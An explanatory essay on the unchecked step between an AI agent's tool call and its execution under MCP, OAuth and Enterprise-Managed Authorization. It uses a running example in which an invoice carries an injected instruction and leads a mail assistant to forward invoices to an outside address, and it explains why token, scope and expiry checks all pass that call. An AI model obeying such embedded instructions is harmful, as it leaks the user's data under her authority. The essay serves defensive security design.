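# The unchecked step between an AI agent's tool call and its execution under OAuth and zero-touch provisioning

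## The step between a tool call and its execution

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks in other software, such as searching files, changing database records or sending messages. The model only produces text, so to act it outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, for other software to execute. The host is the application that runs the model, receives its tool calls and passes them on for execution. Desktop chat assistants and code editors with a built-in model are both hosts.

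Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting models to tools and data. The US National Security Agency's security guide *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) calls it the de facto standard in its field. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

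The services behind such tools hold people's mail, code and money, so an agent needs somebody's permission to use them. That permission often comes through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise an application to act on an account without giving it the password. A newer MCP extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization (EMA), moves the approval from the individual user to the organisation's identity provider, the system through which staff sign in. This is called zero-touch provisioning because employees don't have to approve each connection separately. Both arrangements fix in advance what an agent may connect to and which kinds of operation it may perform there, but neither checks, when the model emits a particular call, whether the user wanted it.

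### From the request to the effect

Suppose an office worker has an AI assistant that has permission to read and send mail from her account. She asks it to total this week's invoices and send the figure to a colleague.

Before the worker types anything, the host sets up an MCP client. Each client connects to exactly one MCP server, so a host with five connections runs five clients. The MCP server is a service that offers tools over MCP, in this case for searching, reading and sending mail, and executes the calls it receives. On request, the server lists its tools, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The host gives that list to the model together with the worker's request.

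The model responds with a first tool call, such as a search for messages since Monday that contain the word "invoice". Nothing has happened to the mailbox yet. The host's code passes the call to the client, the client wraps it in a `tools/call` message, and the server runs the search. AI Engineer's *Model Context Protocol* notes that the server may in turn call a separate backend, which here would be the company's mail provider. The results return the same way and join the text from which the model produces its next step.

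A few rounds later, the model has added up the amounts and emits a call to `send_mail` with a recipient and a body. By default, the host, the client and the server handle this call exactly as they handled the searches. The provider then delivers the message, and the worker cannot take it back.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the protocol's July 2026 revision, diagrams this exchange. One arrow from the model to the client shows the choice of a tool, and the next arrow, from the client to the server, shows the call. The diagram has no step between them. The interval in question begins there, once the model has chosen its call, and ends when the call takes effect, so it also includes whatever the MCP server does before the mail provider acts.

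Surapani and colleagues argue that the model only proposes an action, and that the system around it must still decide whether the action is permitted. It is easy to read the model's choice as that permission, especially since the protocol describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that a model can find and invoke them on its own based on the context and the user's prompt.

### What OAuth settles beforehand

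OAuth divides the granting of access among four roles. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2021), from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, uses the stock example of a person who wants prints of photos she keeps on a sharing site. She is the resource owner, the printing service is the client, and the photo site is the resource server. Instead of giving the printing service her password, she signs in to an authorization server, which the photo site trusts, and approves the request there. The authorization server then issues the printing service an access token, a credential that the photo site accepts until it expires or somebody revokes it. *OAuth 2.0* (Hardt, 2012) is the published standard. Its successor, *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), was still a draft in September 2026, when revision 16 came out.

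A token permits only the operations covered by its scopes, which are labels that each name a class of operations. A typical approval screen describes these scopes to the user in ordinary words, such as permission to read your mail and send mail in your name. When she clicks "Allow", she consents to those classes of operations for as long as the grant lasts. Approval of a single action is separate. NSA observes that many MCP implementations first ask for access to an account such as GitHub and later ask for a "yes" to a particular action, while some have no way to codify approvals of this kind.

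Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) assigns OAuth's roles to MCP components. The MCP server is the resource server, and the MCP client is the OAuth client, acting on behalf of the resource owner. The authorization server may be hosted with the MCP server or run by a separate party. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, stresses that this involves more parties than the older model of a user and an application.

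In the mailbox example, the worker approves the connection once, and the client receives a token with two scopes, say `mail.read` and `mail.send`. The client then attaches the token to every HTTP request it makes to the server.

For every tool call, the server must validate the token and confirm that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server and no other. If the token lacks a scope that the operation needs, the server should refuse and name the missing scope. These checks all concern the credential. Chawla points out in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Is a Foundation, Not a Ceiling* that a scope can express very little. For example, `mail.send` lets its holder write to any recipient, but it cannot specify which recipient or whether the user meant to send a given message.

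However, the same MCP text allows, but does not require, a server to determine the necessary scopes from a request's arguments. A mail server could therefore require an extra scope for recipients outside the company. Authorization is optional in MCP, and a server that runs as a process on the worker's machine normally takes its credentials from the environment instead of through OAuth.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorization determines whether the rules in force allow the action. Surapani and colleagues explain that an agent can pass the first and fail the second, because it may hold genuine credentials for the worker's account and still exceed what she delegated. Authorization can also happen at different times. The authorization server or the identity provider makes a grant-time decision when it issues or renews a token, considering the application and the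 scopes. A per-call check is an authorization decision about one tool call and its arguments, made before the call runs. OAuth and EMA standardise the grant-time decision and the later token check on each request.

### Three calls with the same permission

One of this week's invoices might contain a sentence asking any assistant that processes the message to forward the week's invoices to an outside address. Text like this is called prompt injection when an agent reads it and follows it as if it were an instruction from its user. The attack is possible because the model receives both the invoice and the worker's request as text and may fail to keep them apart. Surapani and colleagues use an inbox as their example of a tool that an agent needs permission to read and that strangers can use to send text to the model.

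No attacker is necessary, either. The company may employ two people with the colleague's first name, and the model may pick the wrong one.

| | The call she wanted | After an injected instruction | After a plain mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `send_mail` | `send_mail` | `send_mail` |
| Recipient | the colleague she meant | an address from an invoice | a namesake in another department |
| Content | the total | the week's invoices | the total |
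| Scope needed | `mail.send` | `mail.send` | `mail.send` |
| Token | valid for this server | valid for this server | valid for this server |

The token check covers the last two rows, which are the same in every column. Only the arguments distinguish the right call from the two wrong ones, and someone has to compare them with what the worker asked for to tell which call is right.

Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case in which the user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. A message in the inbox requests a payment or the forwarding of data. The main agent passes this to a finance sub-agent without the read-only restriction, and the service at the end receives a valid credential and carries out the request. Preserving that restriction would have blocked the action. The same fix would not work in the mailbox example, because the agent's job includes sending mail and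 it therefore needs the permission that the injected instruction abuses. Security researchers call a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority a confused deputy, and the debate over whether narrower permissions can solve the problem starts from that idea.

### What may already stand in the interval

Tool calls are sometimes checked before they execute. Three kinds of check may already be in place, and they differ in the information available to them and in how strongly the protocol recommends or requires them.

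The most familiar check is the host's approval prompt, which shows the pending action and waits for a click. Under the MCP text on tools, a person SHOULD always be able to deny a call, and clients SHOULD show the user the arguments before contacting the server. Internet standards use MUST for a requirement and SHOULD for a recommendation that an implementer may set aside for good reason. The general overview of Model Context Protocol sounds stricter where it says that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", but this "must" is in lower case, and by the overview's own rule such words have their special force only in capitals. The overview also acknowledges that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Where the prompt exists, it could well keep the invoices from being forwarded, provided that the worker reads the recipient's address before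 she clicks.

A second place for a check is a hook in the agent framework, the library or product on which a developer builds the agent. The framework runs the developer's own code in the hook before each tool call, and that code can refuse the call. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, lists several existing hooks, including `PreToolUse` in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and `on_tool_start` in the LangChain library. The developer decides what a hook checks. A simple rule could allow mail only to company addresses. A more elaborate one could keep a record of earlier calls and become stricter once the agent has read something sensitive. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, treats such history-based checks separately from checks on a single call and its arguments. According to the survey, checks in the framework may miss actions on other execution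 paths, such as those in processes that a tool starts.

The third is the permission rules of the service itself. The protocol is strictest here, since MCP servers MUST validate their inputs, implement "proper access controls" and limit the rate of calls. A mail server might refuse outside recipients or cap the number of messages per hour. However, the implementer decides what counts as proper, and the Model Context Protocol deliberately limits the information available to the server. Under its architecture, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation. They receive the context they need, and the full history stays with the host. This has good privacy reasons, but the mail server gets only a recipient and a body, so it cannot check them against the worker's request to send a total to a colleague.

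So the party with a firm duty to check does not normally have the user's request, and the host, which does have it, faces only a recommendation. The same architecture makes the host responsible for enforcing consent requirements and handling the user's authorization decisions, but does not prescribe how. Surapani and colleagues find a trade-off wherever a check might be placed, with checks close to the model having more information about the task but less power to enforce anything than checks close to the resource.

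The pre-execution gap is the step between the model choosing a tool call and the call taking effect, when no delegation standard requires anyone to judge whether the call should run. "Should run" means that the call serves the user's task, which is a narrower test than whether the token covers it. This definition concerns what the standards require, so a given deployment may have no gap in practice. If the worker's host shows her every outgoing message and she reads it, she can judge whether it should be sent, though OAuth and EMA don't require this check. If the host approves calls automatically, the hook is empty and the mail server checks only scopes, the deployment has the gap but may still conform to every specification involved.

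### Three names for the problem

The phrase "post-prompt, pre-execution" comes from Chawla's post for Arcade.dev, which describes the protocol as it stood in June 2026. It refers to the gap between the model's choice of a tool call and the execution of that call, which Chawla says EMA and zero-touch OAuth leave open by design. Arcade sells a product for this step, and the post ends by describing it, so the post's claims about urgency deserve some skepticism. Its technical claims are more reliable because anyone can compare them with the specifications, and MCP's own authorization text supports what Chawla says about scopes and token checks. He also concedes, as a pure sales pitch would not, that individual servers may enforce their own rules on each request and that an injected action may still pass a per-call check if it stays within the rules.

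Uchibeke had already named a "pre-action authorization problem" in March 2026. He works for APort Technologies, which also has a commercial interest in the field. As he sees it, either the model decides whether a tool call runs, on the strength of its training, or the application does, through whatever input checks its developers happened to write, and neither amounts to a declared policy that a system enforces in the same way every time. His remedy gives a good idea of what the name covers. He defines a function

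authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

in which T is the tool call with its parameters and context, P a signed record of the agent's identity, capabilities and limits, and Π a set of written rules. The function returns a decision D, which can be to allow the call, to deny it or to refer it to a person, together with a signed log entry L. The same inputs must always give the same decision, so no language model takes part in it.

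That is a problem of missing rules, which is narrower than the question of whether a call serves the user's task. Uchibeke excludes content-level attacks and permitted actions that have unintended side effects. In the mailbox example, a rule against outside recipients would stop the invoices from being forwarded, but the total would still go to the wrong colleague, who also has a company address.

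The "runtime enforcement gap" that Surapani and colleagues described in September 2026 is wider in most respects. It is the gap between the policies people state when they design a system and the controls that operate when an agent calls a tool. An instruction such as "ask before sending" falls into this gap if nothing in the software makes the agent ask, whether or not OAuth is involved. They describe three practices that leave the gap open. Some systems approve a broad tool or account before the work begins, some shorten the list of tools but leave each remaining tool with wide powers, and some only keep logs, which cannot undo a sent message. Their review excludes vendor marketing, which makes it a useful balance to the other two texts, but it is a narrative survey and reports no new experiments.

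Part of the gap they describe is close to the pre-execution gap. They argue that the large cloud providers' access controls can already restrict which categories of tool an agent may use. These controls cannot express that a specific call is permitted for this task and on behalf of this user, and the authors call this missing part the semantic portion. They also want checks to consider sequences of calls. Reading a sensitive file and sending an email may each be fine, but doing one after the other can leak the file. The worker's assistant has to read the invoices and send a message, so a check that looks at each call without its history could approve every step of sending them to the outside address.

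## What the OAuth and zero-touch specifications check, and when

Before the assistant can search the worker's mail, its client needs an access token, which several parties must approve. The specifications define who these parties are, what each decides, and on what information.

### A token with the user's consent

In the ordinary flow, the client first contacts the mail server without a token, and the server returns HTTP status 401, "Unauthorized", with the address of a metadata document. Under the Model Context Protocol's authorization rules, the server should also name the scopes that the request needs. So far, the only decision has been the server operator's choice of what kind of access each operation requires.

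The metadata document names one or more authorization servers, which issue tokens. The client then picks one and downloads its description, which includes the address where users sign in. The client also needs an identifier that the authorization server recognises. It may have one from an earlier registration, or it may use a web address where its maker publishes the application's details for the authorization server to fetch and validate. The protocol has deprecated a third method, in which the client registers itself on the spot, but it remains available for older servers. At this step the authorization server decides whether to deal with the application, based on the application's identity.

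Next, the client should request the scopes named in the refusal. If the server named none, the client should request every scope in the server's metadata, a list that is supposed to contain only what basic use requires. If that list contains `mail.read` and `mail.send`, the client asks for both on the first connection, even if the worker has only wanted a search so far.

Then the client opens a browser window at the authorization server. The worker signs in, sees which application is requesting which scopes, and clicks "Allow". This is the only step in the flow where a person makes a decision. The authorization request identifies the client, the scopes and the mail server, but it has no standard field for what she may have just asked the assistant to do.

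The worker's approval reaches the client as a one-time code. If the response identifies the authorization server that sent it, the client must check that this is the server it started from, which guards against a response from an impostor. The client then sends the code back with a secret whose hash it sent at the beginning, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it without the secret. A match shows that this is the client the worker approved, and the authorization server issues the access token. It may also issue a refresh token, which lets the client get new access tokens later while the worker is doing something else.

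From here on, the client attaches the access token to every request. The protocol's diagram of the flow ends with a note that communication "continues with valid token". The worker makes no further decision unless the consent screen reappears, which may happen if the client can no longer renew its token or if a call needs a scope that the token lacks.

### Company policy in place of the screen

EMA uses a mechanism older than MCP. In *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, Parecki and McGuinness (2024) proposed in March 2024, eight months before MCP came out, letting an application use proof of a person's sign-in to get a token for another company's service. On 4 June 2025, Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, brought the idea to MCP as SEP-990 (Specification Enhancement Proposal). Both of his aims for it concerned connections. It would spare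 employees the work of connecting each service by hand, and it would give administrators "visibility and control over which MCP Servers are able to be used".

The mechanism's current definition is in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026), an IETF working-group draft last revised on 21 May 2026. It defines the ID-JAG, a signed statement from the identity provider that a client exchanges for an access token. The draft could still change, although MCP has declared the extension that relies on it stable.

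Under EMA, an administrator makes the first decision before the worker has signed in to anything, by adding the mail server to the identity provider's register of approved servers and setting who may use it. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* lists group membership, role and conditional access rules as the inputs for such a policy. Conditional access rules are commonly based on factors such as the device a person signs in from.

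In the morning the worker signs in to the assistant with her company account. The identity provider authenticates her, perhaps with a second factor, and gives the client an ID token, a signed statement of who signed in and to which application. One login is enough for all the servers her employer has approved for her.

The client now presents the ID token to the identity provider and requests an ID-JAG. It must name the authorization server that will receive the ID-JAG, and it can name the mail server and the scopes it wants. According to Parecki and colleagues, the identity provider must confirm that the ID token is genuine and belongs to the client that presents it. Instead of showing a consent screen, the identity provider then applies the administrator's policy to decide whether this client may act for this person at this service with these scopes, and it may grant fewer scopes than requested.

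The client presents the ID-JAG to the mail server's authorization server, which verifies the signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time and whether the client presenting the ID-JAG is the one named in it. The authorization server also applies its own local policy, under which it can narrow the scopes further or refuse the request. If the checks pass and the policy allows it, the authorization server issues an access token without needing the worker's consent. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors*, written for companies whose MCP servers connect to its assistant Claude, describes this exchange as a single background request with no browser redirect. The mail server then receives the same kind of token as it would after the interactive flow.

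Repeated calls work as before. The identity provider takes no part in them, because the mail server trusts its own authorization server and has no direct relationship with the identity provider. The EMA page's diagram shows policy evaluation once, before the identity provider returns the ID-JAG. The later loop contains only calls and responses.

How soon the identity provider decides again depends on how long the tokens last. In the draft's example for AI agents, the response that delivers the ID-JAG gives it a lifetime of 300 seconds, and the access token lasts 86,400 seconds, or one day. Anthropic tells server operators that a one-hour access token would cause no extra logins, because Claude uses a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider to fetch new ID-JAGs without user interaction. Each renewal should reflect the worker's current attributes and the current policy, so a worker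 who moves to another department could lose access within the hour. Neither the draft nor the EMA page lists the assistant's recent actions among the inputs to this decision.

### What an ID-JAG contains

The pieces of information in an ID-JAG are called claims. Only seven are mandatory: `iss`, `sub`, `aud`, `client_id`, `jti`, `iat` and `exp`. The table groups the draft's claims by subject and gives their values for the mailbox example.

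| Subject | Claims | For the worker's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer and recipient | `iss`, `aud`, `tenant`, `aud_tenant` | the company's identity provider; the mail service's authorization server |
| Person | `sub`, `sub_id`, `aud_sub`, `email` | the worker |
| Application or other actor | `client_id`, `act` | the assistant's client |
| Sign-in | `auth_time`, `acr`, `amr` | nine o'clock, with a second factor |
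| The ID-JAG itself | `jti`, `iat`, `exp` | a serial number, the time of issue and the expiry time |
| Key | `cnf` | a fingerprint of the client's key, if it uses one |
| Access | `resource`, `scope`, `authorization_details` | the mail server, with `mail.read` and `mail.send` |

None of these claims describes the task the worker has set or the arguments of a call, and even `scope` is optional. The closest is `authorization_details`, which can express more structured permissions than a scope, such as permission to read the channels at one address. But the identity provider still sets its content when it issues the ID-JAG.

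The `act` claim identifies whoever acts on the person's behalf, but Parecki and colleagues leave its processing to future extensions. They also warn that the client's identity is no substitute for the actor's. So if the assistant hands part of a job to a sub-agent, the mail service has no standard way to learn this from the ID-JAG.

The draft permits additional claims, so a company could add one that states the worker's task. That claim would only help if the client requested a new ID-JAG for each task and some later party compared the tool calls with the stated task. The draft describes no such comparison. Its example for AI agents uses two scopes, `agent.read` and `agent.write`, and ends when the agent makes a request with a valid token.

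### The forwarded invoices, check by check

Suppose the client obtained its token at 9:00. At 11:00 the worker asks for this week's total. The model reads the invoice with the injected instruction and emits a `send_mail` call to an outside address, with the week's invoices in the body. To isolate what the delegation standards contribute, assume the host approves calls automatically and the mail server has no rule about recipients.

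The server validates the token before it runs the call. It makes the same checks in both flows, which differ only in how the token was obtained.

| Check | After a consent screen | Under EMA |
|---|---|---|
| Validity: did the right authorization server issue the token? | Yes, after the worker clicked "Allow" | Yes, in exchange for an ID-JAG |
| Audience: is the token for this mail server? | Yes, the client named the server when it asked for the token | Yes, the token is for the mail server that the administrator approved |
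| Expiry: is the token still in force? | Yes | Yes |
| Scope: does the token cover sending mail? | Yes, the worker approved `mail.send` | Yes, the company's policy allows `mail.send` |

The call passes every check even though they all work correctly, because each exists to stop a different problem. The audience check prevents a token issued for one server from working at another, and the expiry time limits how long a stolen token is useful. In this case, the worker's own client is sending the message to the server the token was issued for, and nobody has stolen or forged anything.

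Stronger credentials wouldn't change this. The draft includes an option called proof of possession, in which the client shows that it holds a particular cryptographic key each time it uses a token. This protects against theft, because a copied token is useless without the key, but in the mailbox example the client that makes the unwanted call holds the key.

An expired token would only cause a short delay. The server would return a 401, and the client would use its refresh token or, under EMA, a fresh ID-JAG to get a new access token and try again. The authorization server or the identity provider would then make a new grant-time decision based on the same facts about the worker, the client and the mail service.

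### In what sense the gap is there by design

Chawla correctly wrote that EMA leaves this gap open by design. According to the EMA page, the identity provider controls "which MCP servers employees can access, and under what conditions". The policy sets those conditions, such as group and role. EMA thus moves the decision about connections from the employee to the employer without changing what the decision covers.

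The division of labour is also reasonable. An identity provider serves many unrelated applications and doesn't normally know what counts as a suspicious recipient in one of them. To judge the worker's messages, it would need to see every message and her request to the assistant, which would put a lot of private material in one more place. Parecki and colleagues want the identity provider to centralise sign-in and the decision to connect, while the service's authorization server keeps control of its own tokens. MCP likewise leaves it to implementers to enforce its consent principles.

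Still, "by design" could suggest more deliberation than the documents record. SEP-990 and the EMA page address a different problem, which companies had complained about, and neither discusses checking individual tool calls.

### What the NSA found in May 2026

The NSA's guide appeared a month before EMA became stable and refers to the protocol's November 2025 revision. It doesn't assess EMA, but its findings on approval, authorization and tokens show what EMA had to build on.

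Besides complaining that some implementations cannot codify a user's "yes", NSA warns that a server the user has already approved can often change its capabilities or the data it reaches without new approval, frequently without the user's knowledge. The mail server in the example could add a tool that forwards whole folders. If `mail.send` covered the new tool, the existing token would too, regardless of whether it was the worker or her employer who had approved the connection.

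MCP makes authorization optional. Many implementations omit authentication altogether, and those that have it often don't distinguish between permission to read, create, update and delete. The protocol leaves implementers to tie sessions to identities, and it has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. EMA partly addresses these gaps by providing a verified company identity and allowing access to each server to be granted by role.

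The third finding concerns bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The NSA objects that the core protocol doesn't mandate how tokens expire, rotate or become invalid after revocation, and warns that an attacker could replay messages or take over a session. It recommends cryptographic signatures on messages, with expiry times and replay protection. These measures address theft and tampering, but they wouldn't stop the forwarded invoices, because the worker's client would sign that call like any other.

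Two of the NSA's other recommendations come closer to addressing the pre-execution gap. The NSA recommends validating every tool call's parameters against a schema, expected ranges and the intended context, and filtering outgoing connections for leaking data. In the mailbox example, the outside address is well formed, so a schema check alone would let it through, but a filter might detect the invoices. The example fits the guide's conclusion that MCP's security depends on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees".

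The July 2026 revision of the MCP specification has normative security requirements, although Mohiuddin, in an individual draft submitted to the IETF, makes the stronger claim that the specification has none. Its authorization rules alone contain many MUSTs, such as the duty to reject tokens issued for another server. Those duties concern the credential, however, and Mohiuddin would be correct if he had claimed only that the specification does not require a call to fit the user's task.

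### The case for central approval

Carleton (2026), a core maintainer of MCP, announced in *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* on 18 June 2026 that the extension of that name (EMA) was stable. He presents it as an answer to a common complaint in companies that repeated consent prompts were among the biggest difficulties in managing connections. Okta was the first identity provider to support EMA. Anthropic had built it into its clients Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Visual Studio Code had also added client support. Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it on their servers. Although the extension was stable, Anthropic's documentation still listed the feature in July as a beta with a waiting list.

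The best reply to Chawla's criticism is that the consent screen never approved individual calls either. A worker who clicked "Allow" in January could not have known about an invoice that arrived in June. EMA therefore removes no check between a tool call and its execution. It may even make the remaining checks more effective, if people pay more attention to important prompts when they see fewer pointless ones, though Carleton offers no measurements of this.

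EMA also adds protections that individual consent lacks. When employees each connect services themselves, a security team can't apply one policy to them all. Employees may also connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. EMA doesn't have them choose an account, which Carleton argues makes it much easier to keep company data out of personal accounts. This could also matter for injected instructions, since an agent following them might send company files to a personal account.

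Carleton's other benefit is a single audit trail of access decisions across every connector. In the mailbox example, it would presumably show that the identity provider let the assistant's client connect to the mail server for this worker at nine o'clock. It wouldn't show a message sent to an outside address at eleven, because the identity provider never receives that call. To trace the message, investigators would need the kind of log the NSA recommends, which records the exact parameters of every tool call and the identities involved. A party other than the identity provider has to keep that log.

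When an administrator withdraws an employee's access at the identity provider, the provider immediately stops issuing new ID-JAGs for that employee, but the ID-JAG draft has no rule that cancels access tokens another company's authorization server has already issued. The Model Context Protocol page on EMA, however, describes the withdrawal as "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients".

If the administrator blocks the worker's access at 9:05, five minutes after her client got its token, the client can keep sending mail until the token expires, unless the mail service learns of the withdrawal in some other way. The token would expire at nine the next morning with the draft's example lifetime of a day, or at 10:00 with a lifetime of an hour. Short lifetimes make the claim of immediate revocation nearly true, but Anthropic points out that the service's authorization server sets them,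 so the employer depends on the service to keep them short. Even so, one withdrawal that takes effect within an hour is clearly better than tracking down dozens of separate approvals when somebody leaves the company.

EMA's defenders have commercial interests, as Chawla does. Parecki is director of identity standards at Okta, which sells the identity provider that EMA needs. The two sides hardly disagree on the technical claims. EMA improves control over connections, and servers can still apply stricter rules to each call.

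### Step-up authorization

The protocol already lets a server require more permission mid-session, through step-up authorization. Suppose the mail server's extra scope for outside recipients is called `mail.send.external`. The server reads the recipient in the injected call, finds that the token lacks this scope, and returns status 403 with the scope's name. The server should list all missing scopes at once so that the user doesn't have to approve one operation several times.

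A client that acts for a user should then try to get a token with the missing scope. It goes through authorization again, requesting its earlier scopes plus the missing one, and retries the original call a few times at most. In the ordinary flow, this can bring the worker back to the browser, where she learns that the assistant is requesting permission to send mail outside the company. She asked for a message to a colleague, so she has good reason to refuse. This is the closest OAuth comes to a per-call check, because the arguments of a particular call triggered the request for her consent.

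But she still isn't approving that call. The screen need not show her the address or the invoices. Her approval also covers later calls. If she agreed last month to let the assistant write to the company's accountant, the token already includes `mail.send.external`, and the assistant sends the invoices without asking her again. The protocol encourages clients to keep earlier scopes when they request new ones, since they would otherwise lose permissions that other operations need. A busy assistant's token is therefore likely to gain scopes over time.

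Under EMA, step-up may involve no person. The EMA page tells clients to handle scope errors gracefully without prescribing how, but it tells them not to send the user to the MCP authorization server's approval page. The obvious alternative is to request a new ID-JAG with the extra scope. The administrator's policy then determines whether to grant it, and the result must be the same for the accountant and the thief. Most companies have to let at least some employees write to outsiders, and for those employees the client would get the scope and retry the call.

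Parecki and colleagues allow the identity provider to require a fresh sign-in when the earlier one was too weak for the access requested. This is step-up authentication, which is easily confused with the similarly named step-up authorization. The worker has to return to a screen, but only to prove who she is.

### What goes when nobody sees a consent screen

The consent screen had some value because it let the worker see that a connection was about to be made and decline it. Under EMA, she may not know which services her assistant can reach. The administrator does know, but doesn't know what she is working on today, so can't tell which connections she needs.

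EMA will also give agents more connections. Carleton complains that the effort of individual authorization keeps most of a company's available tools "switched off". That reduces productivity, but it also limits what an injected instruction can reach. An assistant connected only to mail can leak data only by mail, while one connected at first login to mail, chat, design files and a project tracker has more places to pick up hostile text and more ways to send data out. Administrators can limit these connections by group and role, but a role covers everything in somebody's job, and most tasks need only a small part of it. Carleton reports adopters but no figures on connections per user, so it is unclear how much EMA widens an agent's reach in practice.

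The clearest loss is the user prompt at first use. Some MCP servers postpone authorization until a client calls a protected tool. If Claude calls one without a token, it normally shows the user a card with a "Connect" button and starts the interactive flow. According to Anthropic's documentation, if the employer has set up EMA for that server, a silent exchange replaces this flow, and Claude then retries the tool call without showing a prompt.

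If the injected instruction tells the assistant to copy the invoices into a design tool that the worker has never used, the ordinary flow would show her a card asking her to connect the tool while she was waiting for a total. She might click through it, but she would have a chance to notice. With EMA, the client would obtain a token and the copy would go ahead without the card. The card was never meant as a safeguard against prompt injection and would appear only on the first call to that server, but it does interrupt the interval between a tool call and its execution, and EMA removes it. The claim that EMA takes no check out of the interval therefore needs an exception for servers that ask for authorization on first use.

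EMA doesn't remove the host's approval prompts. "Zero-touch" refers only to setting up connections, as InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) makes clear. A host can use EMA and still show the worker every outgoing message before it sends the call to the server. An organisation that took "zero-touch" as a reason to switch off those prompts too would lose a check that EMA leaves in place.

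### The July 2026 revision and the search for a per-call extension

MCP's next revision came out on 28 July 2026, less than six weeks after EMA became stable. Most of its authorization changes help clients and servers verify each other's identity. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, lists clearer guidance on finding the right authorization server and a new requirement to check who issued an authorization response. A client that registers itself must now also declare what type of application it is. According to the changelog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), a client also must not reuse one authorization server's credentials at another, and must register again if the authorization server changes.

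One item in the changelog does concern a call's arguments. It lets tool descriptions use the full vocabulary of JSON Schema, the notation in which a server describes the arguments it accepts. A mail server could use a schema to accept only addresses at the company's own domain, which would stop the forwarded invoices. But the schema is the same for every task, so it would also block a message the worker wanted to send to the accountant.

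As of August 2026, no authorization extension had filled the gap. Model Context Protocol's official list had two, EMA and OAuth Client Credentials. OAuth Client Credentials lets one machine authenticate to another without user interaction, so it has no consent screen. Both extensions are optional, and a client has to support them explicitly. The interest group responsible for EMA is chartered to collect experience from deployments and to make identity providers, clients and servers from different makers work together. According to the charter, the flow is valuable only when all three interoperate.

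Specifications for per-call checks exist outside the protocol. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* describes a component that intercepts tool calls, limits their rate and passes them through an approval stage before they reach the server. The gateway must deny the call if one of its parts fails. A company can put such a gateway in front of its MCP servers today, but the specification is one of Microsoft's own for agents, and a deployment without the gateway can still conform to MCP and EMA.

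## Whether narrower permissions could close the gap: the theoretical arguments

If `mail.send` is too broad, an obvious remedy is to issue a narrower permission. A narrow enough one might let the worker's assistant send the total to her colleague and do nothing else, making a later check unnecessary. Security researchers were arguing about this kind of remedy before the web existed, and the debate over agents still centres on two of their ideas.

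### Checking every access

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of complete mediation in 1975. Shostack's *Friday Star Wars and the Principle of Complete Mediation* quotes its opening: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority."

OAuth technically complies, because the mail server validates the token on every request. But that validation mostly confirms an earlier decision. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted designers to be skeptical of proposals "to gain performance by remembering the result of an authority check". An access token is such a remembered result. It records that at nine o'clock somebody allowed this client to send mail.

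Saltzer and Schroeder worried that authority might change in the meantime, as when an administrator withdraws the worker's access while her token is still valid. With the forwarded invoices, her authority is the same at eleven as it was at nine. In the same passage, they wrote that complete mediation requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, which is more relevant to the invoices. The mail server can identify the client that sent the call, but it can't determine whether the instruction behind the call came from the worker or from an invoice.

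The principle therefore determines when a check should happen but gives little guidance on what it should consider. Surapani and colleagues propose consulting two records together at each tool call an agent makes. A delegation graph shows who holds authority and who passed it on, while a provenance graph shows where the content that led to the action came from. OAuth supplies much of the delegation graph. The invoice's author appears only in the provenance graph, because nobody gave him any authority.

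### The confused deputy

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler that Tymshare kept in a directory called SYSX, and could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler had permission to write to files in SYSX because, according to EPFL's summary, it also collected usage statistics there. The system's billing file was in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the debugging output file, and the compiler overwrote it.

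The customer had no right to access the billing file, but the operating system checked whether the compiler could write to it, and the compiler had permission. UT Austin's lecture slides *The Confused Deputy* trace the failure to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer and the system.

An assistant that reads an invoice while holding the worker's token is in much the same position. The invoice's author can't send mail from the worker's account, but the assistant can, and the mail server checks only the assistant's permission. Surapani and colleagues therefore class prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, in which untrusted content is acted on with the user's authority. They see it as a way around authorization, so they look for a remedy in the software that enforces permissions as well as in the model's training.

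Hardy's remedy, named in his subtitle "or why capabilities might have been invented", is the capability, an unforgeable ticket that designates an object and proves the holder's right to use it. With capabilities, the customer would have given the compiler a ticket for the output file, and he had none for the billing file. The compiler would have used his ticket to write debugging output and its own to write statistics.

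This remedy works for a compiler because its programmer knows which input is the file name and which authority belongs with it. Nothing in a tool call shows whether the worker's request or the invoice prompted it, so the host can't match the call to the right ticket. A bearer token also already resembles a capability, and the assistant holds its token legitimately.

Capabilities would help more if the host gave the assistant only the tickets needed for the current task, such as one for the colleague's address. Tickets that narrow might also block the message to the namesake, which the compiler story doesn't cover because sending that message involves no borrowed authority. The benefit depends on how narrow a permission can be when someone has to issue it in advance.

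### Operators and operations

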